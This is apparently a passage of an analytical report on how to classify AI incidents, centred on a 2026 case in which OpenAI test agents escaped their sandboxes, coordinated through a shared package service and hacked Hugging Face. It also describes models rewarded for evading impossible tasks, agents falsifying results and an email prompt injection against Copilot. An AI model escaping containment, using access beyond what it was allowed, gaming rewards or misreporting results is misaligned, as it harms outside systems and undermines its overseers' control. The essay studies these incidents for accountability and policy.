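| Normal accident | Foundation for American Innovation | Complex systems sometimes fail | Institutions that can respond and learn |

OpenAI's record offers a rough test of whether "security failure" adequately describes the incident. On 5 and 6 July staff treated the problem as a security failure and repaired it competently, but the agents had escaped again by 8 July. The attack required weak software, but repairing the known weakness did not prevent it. The barriers also had a common-cause failure. Agents in supposedly separate sandboxes depended on the same package service, so every agent that could install software could also reach the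 other agents.

How responders classified the incident affected what they did during it. They saw the takeover of a service, so they repaired the service. If they had seen agents in different tests cooperating to escape, they might have asked whether to restart the tests at all. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it now plans a separate procedure for misaligned behaviour.

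The models had a real defect, since training had strengthened the behaviour and most agents on the board joined in. But the defect alone does not explain the harm. The same models behaved far better with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, and a working sandbox would have stopped them from doing anything to Hugging Face. The defect also came from OpenAI's own training, in which the company had unintentionally set impossible tasks and rewarded some agents for getting round them.

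Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI is wrong to regard the problem as "mostly prosaic". This matters for prevention because better alerts and barriers will be less effective if models keep learning ways around them. He also points out that the company's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The employees' reasoning matters for classification because it would show why the June run continued.

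### The warnings and the charge of recklessness

The evidence is strongest for a failure of incident response, and much of it comes from OpenAI's own admissions. Staff had three opportunities to act before the attack: the sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 and 5 July. Stopping the June run might only have delayed the attack, because the model would still have had the habits it learned in training. The restart on 7 July was more important. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until it understood what the agents had been doing, the attack could not have happened when and how it did.

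Hindsight makes the signals easy to pick out, as it did after *Challenger*. A fair judgement would require knowing how many alerts the responders handled in a normal week and how many of those involved agents behaving oddly, but OpenAI has published neither figure. Even so, the July outage was a clear signal. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a company system, and the tests restarted two days later.

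*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. The company did detect it, but recklessness usually means knowing of a danger and ignoring it. According to OpenAI, the people who knew about the message board were not the leaders handling the July outage. That would be an organizational failure, though evidence that the leaders did know would support Hawley.

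California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the company replied that it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had let the agents escape. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough oversight (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, in Turkish).

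Two of the allegations concern how much OpenAI has learned. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint states that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 cases public. The complaint also describes an escape during a training run on 20 September, after the new safeguards were in place. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true, OpenAI detected the escape faster but did not stop the run any sooner. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

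Hawley's comparison with a faulty product is an awkward fit, because the model that drove the attack was never for sale. METR attributed only about 5 per cent of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The comparison is attractive in practice because a company would pay for the harm whether the model, the software or the staff had failed. But the bill he outlined is narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that it would make companies liable when they design agents recklessly, so a court would still have to examine what people knew.

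### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation argued that as technology grows more complicated, people should expect incidents like this and even welcome them, because failures produce knowledge. It cited Perrow for the claim that such accidents are essentially inevitable. Its main example was the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The incident led to the creation of the first Computer Emergency Response Team, although the team's international network took more than a decade to build.

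Several features of the OpenAI case do resemble a system accident. Engineers had built the package service to supply software, but it also connected agents that were supposed to be separate, an unplanned connection like the one on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. The impossible task, the persistent model and the shared service would each have been manageable alone. OpenAI's own phrase, "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", is close to how Perrow describes such accidents.

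The record contradicts "rare and unexpected", however. Agents had set up a message board and reached the internet in May, and had taken over the package service in June. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face. By July, OpenAI employees had watched earlier versions of the interaction, so it was no longer unanticipated. ExploitGym had also already raised the possibility of impossible tasks.

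Tight coupling describes the last stage of the incident better than the whole. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running a command on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several systems in under 13 hours. Before that, staff had slack that they did not use. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack, and OpenAI could have switched off the tests at any time.

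The think tank published its commentary nine days before OpenAI's technical report. It quoted an OpenAI executive's remark that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks", which the report showed to be only partly true. The Morris worm is also a poor example of a system accident, since a mistake in one person's program was enough to cause it. Perrow concluded that society should redesign or abandon the technologies most prone to system accidents. The commentary acknowledges this but argues the opposite, that a society may decide that occasional accidents are less of a burden than redesign. That is a defensible policy, but it requires an estimate of how bad the accidents could be, which calling them "normal" does not provide.

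Anthropic's cases fit Perrow's term even less. An open connection, a false instruction and a missing check are ordinary errors, and an engineer could have predicted how each of the three incidents followed from them.

### One contractor or the same incentives

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from test environments, falsified results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Similar incidents at several companies are a reason to look for a cause outside any one of them.

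A shared contractor explains only part of the pattern. Anthropic's three incidents all involved Irregular's test environments, so they are better counted as one organizational failure. OpenAI, however, ran ExploitGym on its own systems, and its agents broke through barriers that Anthropic's models never encountered. OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour and let it continue, while Anthropic did not notice it. Meta's case would strengthen the argument for a common cause only if its failure was independent too.

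OpenAI and Anthropic both removed safeguards to measure what a model could do and relied on a sandbox to contain it. Neither monitored the tests closely enough to stop them. Anthropic wrote that a test with only fictional targets may have seemed low-risk. Companies could have made this assumption without commercial pressure, because a developer with no competitors would still want to know what its model could do and might still think a simulation harmless.

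The timing of the disclosures is also weak evidence of when the problem began. OpenAI's cases prompted Anthropic to search for its own, and some of those it found were months old. The cluster in July and August reflects when companies started searching.

The public record contains no direct evidence of competitive pressure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions rivals or release dates in its explanation of what went wrong, though a company has little reason to disclose such a cause. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions. The restart one day after the rebuild looks hurried, but it could equally reflect confidence in the repair. The main model was not intended for release, which makes a race to market a less obvious motive, although research models can still help a company stay ahead.

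OpenAI's later actions count somewhat against the idea that competition left it no choice. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run, at what it described as significant cost. One company could evidently slow down alone. But OpenAI did so after a public attack, when continuing would also have hurt it. In June nobody outside the company knew of the problem, and stopping would have had only disadvantages for OpenAI.

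The rules left that decision to the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's incident-reporting requirements may not cover the model that did most of the damage. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents, and Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the industry's voluntary pledge to the White House as unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. As in Arizona before the Uber crash, this gap in the rules allowed the decisions but does not explain why they were made.

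California's lawsuit may produce better evidence, of the kind Vaughan had for *Challenger*. If the case goes ahead, a court could require OpenAI to disclose staff messages from 27 June and from before the restart on 7 July, which would show whether anyone mentioned a deadline or a competitor in them.

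## Tests for telling fault, organizational failure and structure apart

Calling the Hugging Face incident structural may mean that OpenAI connected its test agents in a dangerous way, or that competition pushed OpenAI into taking risks. The public record documents only the dangerous connection. The remedies also differ, because OpenAI could rebuild its software but could not change its market alone.

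### Two meanings of "structure"

In Perrow's theory, the relevant structure is the design of the system itself, meaning which parts can affect each other and how much slack separates them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" for the incentives and surroundings of the people who build and run the system. Writers on AI often mix these two meanings. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) traces structural risks to interactions between the components of a surrounding system, and its examples of components are the rules that shape people's incentives. Kroll and colleagues write that accidents emerge from "system structure", but they also blame "social structural" factors when people fail to act on known hazards.

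An accident can be structural in one sense and not in the other.

| Accident | Structural in its design? | Structural in its incentives? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* | Yes. A gash let oil reach the engine room unnoticed | No sign of it |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Mostly not. One faulty sensor could push the nose down | Yes. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus |
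| Flash crash of 2010 | Yes. Programs from many firms reacted to each other within seconds | Yes. Each firm chose its speed with rivals in mind |
| Wrong setting on a carrier's arresting gear in peacetime | No. The crew knows what will follow | Usually not |

The oil would have spread in the same way even if the tanker's crew had been under no pressure. At Boeing, an engineer could have worked out on paper what a bad sensor reading would do, so Perrow's theory adds little to the explanation.

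Design and incentives can also shape each other. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reading, the tightly coupled railway timetables of 1914 changed governments' incentives. Perrow argued that companies choose tightly coupled designs because they are profitable. His theory does not cover some of the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss, because they involve no accident. For example, AI might favour the largest companies, replace workers or erode privacy while every system works as intended.

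The distinction matters because an owner can usually redesign its own system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. That is a structural cause in Perrow's sense, but OpenAI could change the combination without anyone else's cooperation.

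Writers could make the distinction clearer by using "systemic" for problems in the design and "structural" for problems in the incentives. In a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Emmons asked where the term "structural" came from, since the system safety literature uses "systemic".

### Five tests

An investigator could use any of five tests to decide what best explains an accident:

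1. Part-failure test: did a part fail to do what its specification required?
2. Single-agent test: would changing one agent's behaviour have prevented the harm, or greatly reduced the risk?
3. Foreseeability test: could someone have been expected to foresee the harm, and is that person or organization to blame?
4. Substitution test: would another organization in the same position probably have failed too?
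5. Remedy test: where could someone have made the most effective change?

The result of the part-failure test depends on what counts as a part. Perrow's list of things that can fail includes design, procedures and operators, so an investigator who uses the whole list will find a failure after almost any accident. An investigator who counts only equipment may find none. Kroll and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that the certification process recognized, so only the pilots were left to blame.

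Even when a part has failed, the failure may explain little of the damage. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. The damage spread so far because so many organizations depended on the same product.

The single-agent test has two versions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether changing one agent would reduce the level of risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply the test to the harm itself in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote. They call a harm structural if it arises among several people, organizations or AI systems and nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) or one system's safety controls. This version is much stricter, because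 most accidents need several things to go wrong, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm. The Uber crash would not count as structural, because the operator could have prevented it by watching the road.

A calculation shows why the level of risk is the better measure. Suppose n companies test a dangerous product, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.95^n.

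| Companies | Chance of a disaster | If one company becomes perfectly safe | If every company halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 92% | 72% |

When only one company creates a risk, the best policy is to make that company safe. When 50 companies do, making one of them perfectly safe lowers the total risk by less than half a percentage point, while a rule that halves every company's risk lowers it by about 20 points. Risk therefore becomes structural gradually as the number of independent sources grows. Whether a risk is structural also depends on which risk the investigator means. Uber could do a great deal about the risk that one of its own test cars would kill someone, but much less about the risk that any company's test car would.

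The foreseeability test has the best-developed vocabulary, because lawyers already use one. A reader's comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, lists five legal grades:

| Grade | What the person knew about the harm |
|---|---|
| Intent | Sought it |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of it |
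| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of it |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

These grades are finer than a division into accident and misuse, since recklessness and negligence fall between the two. But they depend on what people knew, and outsiders rarely have good evidence of that. Hindsight also makes most warnings look clearer than they were. Nor do the grades identify the kind of cause, since a foreseeable harm can come from a worn part, a careless company or an industry in which everyone skips the same precaution.

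The substitution test resembles Vaughan's reasoning that new managers at NASA would have faced the same budget and schedule. *Clarifications* similarly describes structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do harm. The test's weakness is that its result depends on what "the same position" includes. If the position includes the company's culture, staff and habits, any substitute will fail, but if it includes only the market and the law, many will succeed. Comparable organizations are also hard to find, and companies that have had similar failures may not disclose them.

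The remedy test has the most support among people who design classifications. Critch and Russell (2023) write in *TASRA* that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every case but be useless.

However, the best remedy does not have to address the cause. Kroll and colleagues recall Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Seat belts save people in crashes that drunk drivers cause, but that does not mean the carmaker caused those crashes. The best remedy also depends on who is choosing it, because a state legislature and a software engineer can change different things.

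### The tests on three cases

The table applies the tests to the Uber crash, the NORAD false alarm of 3 June 1980 and the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died in the NORAD case, so there the tests apply to the alarm itself.

| Test | Uber, 2018 | NORAD, 1980 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part failure | No, unless the operator counts as a part | Yes, a computer chip | Unclear. The sandbox software had weaknesses, but the models had no full specification |
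| Single agent | Yes for this death. For the wider risk, only if a company counts as an agent | Yes for this alarm, no for false alarms in general | Yes, if a company counts as an agent |
| Foreseeability | Yes, by the operator and by Uber | Yes, in general terms | Yes by 7 July, though who knew enough is disputed |
| Substitution | Unknown | Yes for some false alarm, doubtful for this one | Yes for some break-in, unknown for the restart |
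| Remedy | Uber's supervision of operators, or outside review by the state | The format of the test message and a check on outgoing data | The decision to restart the tests, or the training |

In the Uber crash, the part-failure test agrees with the NTSB's probable cause, which put the operator's inattention first, if the operator counts as a part of the system whose job was to watch the road. The car's equipment did what its designers had specified, so a test that covered only equipment would find no failed part.

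Nobody has compared Uber with other developers, so the substitution test has no firm result. Uber's own history offers a partial comparison, because until a few months before the crash it put two people in each car, in much the same market and under the same weak rules. Those conditions did not force it to use one operator, although they may have made the change attractive. The remedy test points to both Uber, which could have made its own cars safer most quickly, and Arizona, which alone could have required outside review of every company's tests.

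The tests disagree most sharply in the NORAD case. A chip failed, so the part-failure test points to a fault. But replacing the chip would have left the system just as vulnerable to the next faulty component, so the remedy test points instead to a test message that resembled a real attack. They differ because the part-failure test identifies what broke, not what made the failure dangerous.

The result of the substitution test for NORAD depends on how narrowly one describes the failure. A Soviet warning system also raised a false alarm three years later, from an unrelated cause, which suggests that anyone running such a system would have false alarms. If the failure is described simply as a false alarm, the test therefore points to the rivalry that required rapid warning. But the Soviet case gives no reason to think another operator would have sent a continuous test message in the format of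 a real warning, so the test points to NORAD when the failure is described that narrowly.

Similar pressure exists in newer technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Such a decision is structural because competition creates the incentive for it, even if engineers then build each weapon with plenty of slack.

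The diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident also depends on how the incident is described. Models from at least three companies broke into real systems during tests, so an event described as "a model broke out of an evaluation" could probably have happened elsewhere, and may have a cause common to the industry. As far as the public record shows, only OpenAI fits the narrower description, "staff found that agents had taken over a company service and restarted the tests two days later", which points to an organizational failure.

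The remedy test also gives two answers here, depending on the period. Keeping the tests switched off would have done the most to stop this attack, but changing the training would do more to prevent later ones.

### Categories, perspectives and codes

People who classify AI risks have dealt with these overlaps in several ways. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made organizational risk its own category, with an accidental cause. Their other three categories are malicious use, with an intentional cause, AI races, with an environmental cause, and rogue AIs, with an internal cause.

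Treating organizational failure as its own category fills a gap in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, where a badly managed company must count as either an accident or a product of its incentives. It also separates Uber's poor supervision from the competition Uber faced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar separation and adds that different pathways may need different safeguards.

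The categories are more useful as a list of causes to check for than as a way to classify single incidents. Hendrycks and his colleagues give the example of a company that, under pressure from an AI race, spends less on information security and lets an AI system leak to someone malicious. That event involves three of their four sources of risk: the AI race, organizational failure and malicious use.

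*Clarifications* avoids the problem by treating structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk. On this view, one can ask how important incentives are as a cause of a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post describes the Uber crash as both an accident risk and a risk with structural causes.

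In a later reply to a comment, one of the post's authors doubted that the concept was worth keeping. The author argued that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that calling a risk structural when the cause is "mostly" incentives is unhelpful if nobody knows what "mostly" means. This is a reasonable objection to labels, but a weaker one to the comparison the post recommended, since one can at least estimate how much a rule would reduce a risk without deciding what to call the risk.

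Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) by the kind of remedy each needs. They do not consider the areas a categorization, because the areas overlap and leave some harms out. In their terms, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas a mistaken one does not know that its actions will cause harm.

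The OpenAI agents noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, which fits misalignment fairly well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had concluded that its surroundings were staged, so its case is closer to a mistake. The decision to restart OpenAI's tests fits neither category. It is also unclear whether that decision would count as structural, because the definition mentions changes to one person or system but not to one organization's conduct.

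Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, sort harms by who is accountable. They designed their questions for harms to a whole society, and an investigator takes them in order:

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact? | Bigger than expected |
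| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

Critch and Russell use the flash crash as their example of diffused responsibility, because many firms' algorithms interacted and no single firm was in charge of the result. The Hugging Face incident was far smaller than the harms they had in mind, but its classification would depend on the answers to the same questions. OpenAI built the main model for research, so the incident resembles the laboratory leaks and repurposed prototypes that Critch and Russell put under "bigger than expected". If OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and ran them anyway, as California's attorney general alleges, "willful indifference" fits better.

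The scheme is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about what the creators expected. It can also hide the role of competition. If several rival companies each build their own system, every disaster has a clearly accountable creator, even if the race between the companies caused them all to take more risk.

Ezell and colleagues record several causes for each incident. They sort factors into system factors, such as training and the software around a model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information an agent receives; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan. They do not assume that an AI agent thinks as a person does. When a factor could belong in two groups, they put it in the one that best helps someone find a remedy.

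Ezell and colleagues' worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was software that did not filter the malicious text, the contextual factor was the email, and the cognitive error was either failing to recognize the instructions as hostile or following them anyway. Each factor suggests a different fix. Ezell and colleagues could not give a more precise account because the public advisories omitted the activity logs and reasoning records that would show what the model did with the email.

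The framework accounts for much of the Hugging Face incident. The rewards for cheating are a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared package service are contextual factors, and the agents' choice to attack an outside company is a cognitive error. But the framework has no organizational category, so it doesn't cover the advice to let the June run continue or the restart on 7 July. This omission is surprising because Ezell and colleagues cite the aviation industry's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. The first two levels would cover both decisions.

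Recording several causes is practical only if different people record the same ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) tested this on 139 of its roughly 700 incidents. Two of its authors independently coded each incident for 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI agents, and could assign it more than one. Their agreement was encouraging, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 across the 12 kinds. But news reports often describe what went wrong between a user and an agent, and seldom describe a company's internal warnings or its fear of a competitor, so agreement on organizational and structural causes would probably be lower.

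*The AI risk repository* (2024) provides indirect evidence for this. It codes risks from the research literature by who causes them and whether they do so on purpose. Researchers consistently describe misuse as intentional human action, but they attribute loss of privacy, overreliance on AI and governance failures to both humans and AI systems, and to both intentional and unintentional action. These codes describe general risks, not particular incidents, but if researchers disagree about who causes a risk, they are unlikely to agree about the incentives behind it.

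### Whether "normal" and "structural" excuse anyone

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wanted to drop the division between accidents and misuse. In his view, the word "accident" makes an obvious risk that developers neglected sound unpredictable, and so absolves them of responsibility. He told a commenter who defended the division that a known side effect is not an accident.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, answered that "accident" has the opposite implication for a product on the market. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

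Ordinary usage supports both of them. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, observed that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, defines accidents as unintentional failures by well-intentioned developers who followed reasonable safety practices. Uber's practices were inadequate, so by this definition the Tempe crash was not an accident, although nobody intended it. At least some writers, then, do use the word in a way that implies innocence, as Krueger feared. The debate relied on examples, and nobody in it tested how readers react. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving people the same account of a crash under different labels and asking who should pay.

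Many agents can be at fault for a harm that no single agent could have prevented. Shah and colleagues summarize structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault", but their definition supports only the weaker claim that changing one agent would not have been enough. In the calculation with 50 companies, each company takes a 5 per cent chance of disaster every year. Stopping one of them would barely change the total risk, yet each is responsible for the risk it takes. Governments are also agents, so legislators who left the rules weak can be at fault even when the explanation is structural.

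The label can still have practical effects. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks outside the scope of their paper because those risks often need new norms or institutions, which are harder for a developer to provide. They add that much of their technical work will also help with these risks. That is a sensible limit for a research paper, but a company that applied the same reasoning to its own conduct would be leaving the problem to others.

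The word "normal" in Perrow's "normal accidents" can be similarly misused to excuse owners. A valid excuse would require showing both that nobody could have foreseen the accident and that running the system was justified. Perrow's theory supports only the first claim, and only for true system accidents. Perrow himself blamed owners for choosing dangerous designs and pressing for production.

There is also good evidence that blaming individuals hides other causes. Kroll and colleagues describe how owners and machine designers in early factories attributed injuries to workers' misuse of the machines. Designers later adopted the principle, set out in a 1915 text, that if a worker's action is essential to safety, the machine should not proceed until the worker has performed it. Many injuries had seemed to result from carelessness only because nobody had considered changing the machine.

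Kroll and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. They give the Uber operator as an example because prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. The term fits her less well than it fits the pilots of Flight 447, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. She may have deserved blame, but blaming her did nothing to improve Uber's supervision of its other operators.

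Investigators can separate finding who is at fault from improving the system. Kroll and colleagues report that high reliability organizations spread responsibility for safety widely, assign decisions to clearly identified people, and investigate failures to improve the system without relying mainly on blaming individuals. This is easier inside one organization than after a public disaster, when courts must decide who pays and witnesses have reasons to stay quiet.

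Blame can also change incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list legal liability among the ways to relieve structural pressure on an industry, if all the companies in it know the rules. Holding one company liable gives its rivals a reason to be careful, so a court case can change the structure they operate in as well as punish the company. Prosecuting a test driver probably has much less effect on incentives, because the companies that decide how to supervise drivers bear none of the penalty.
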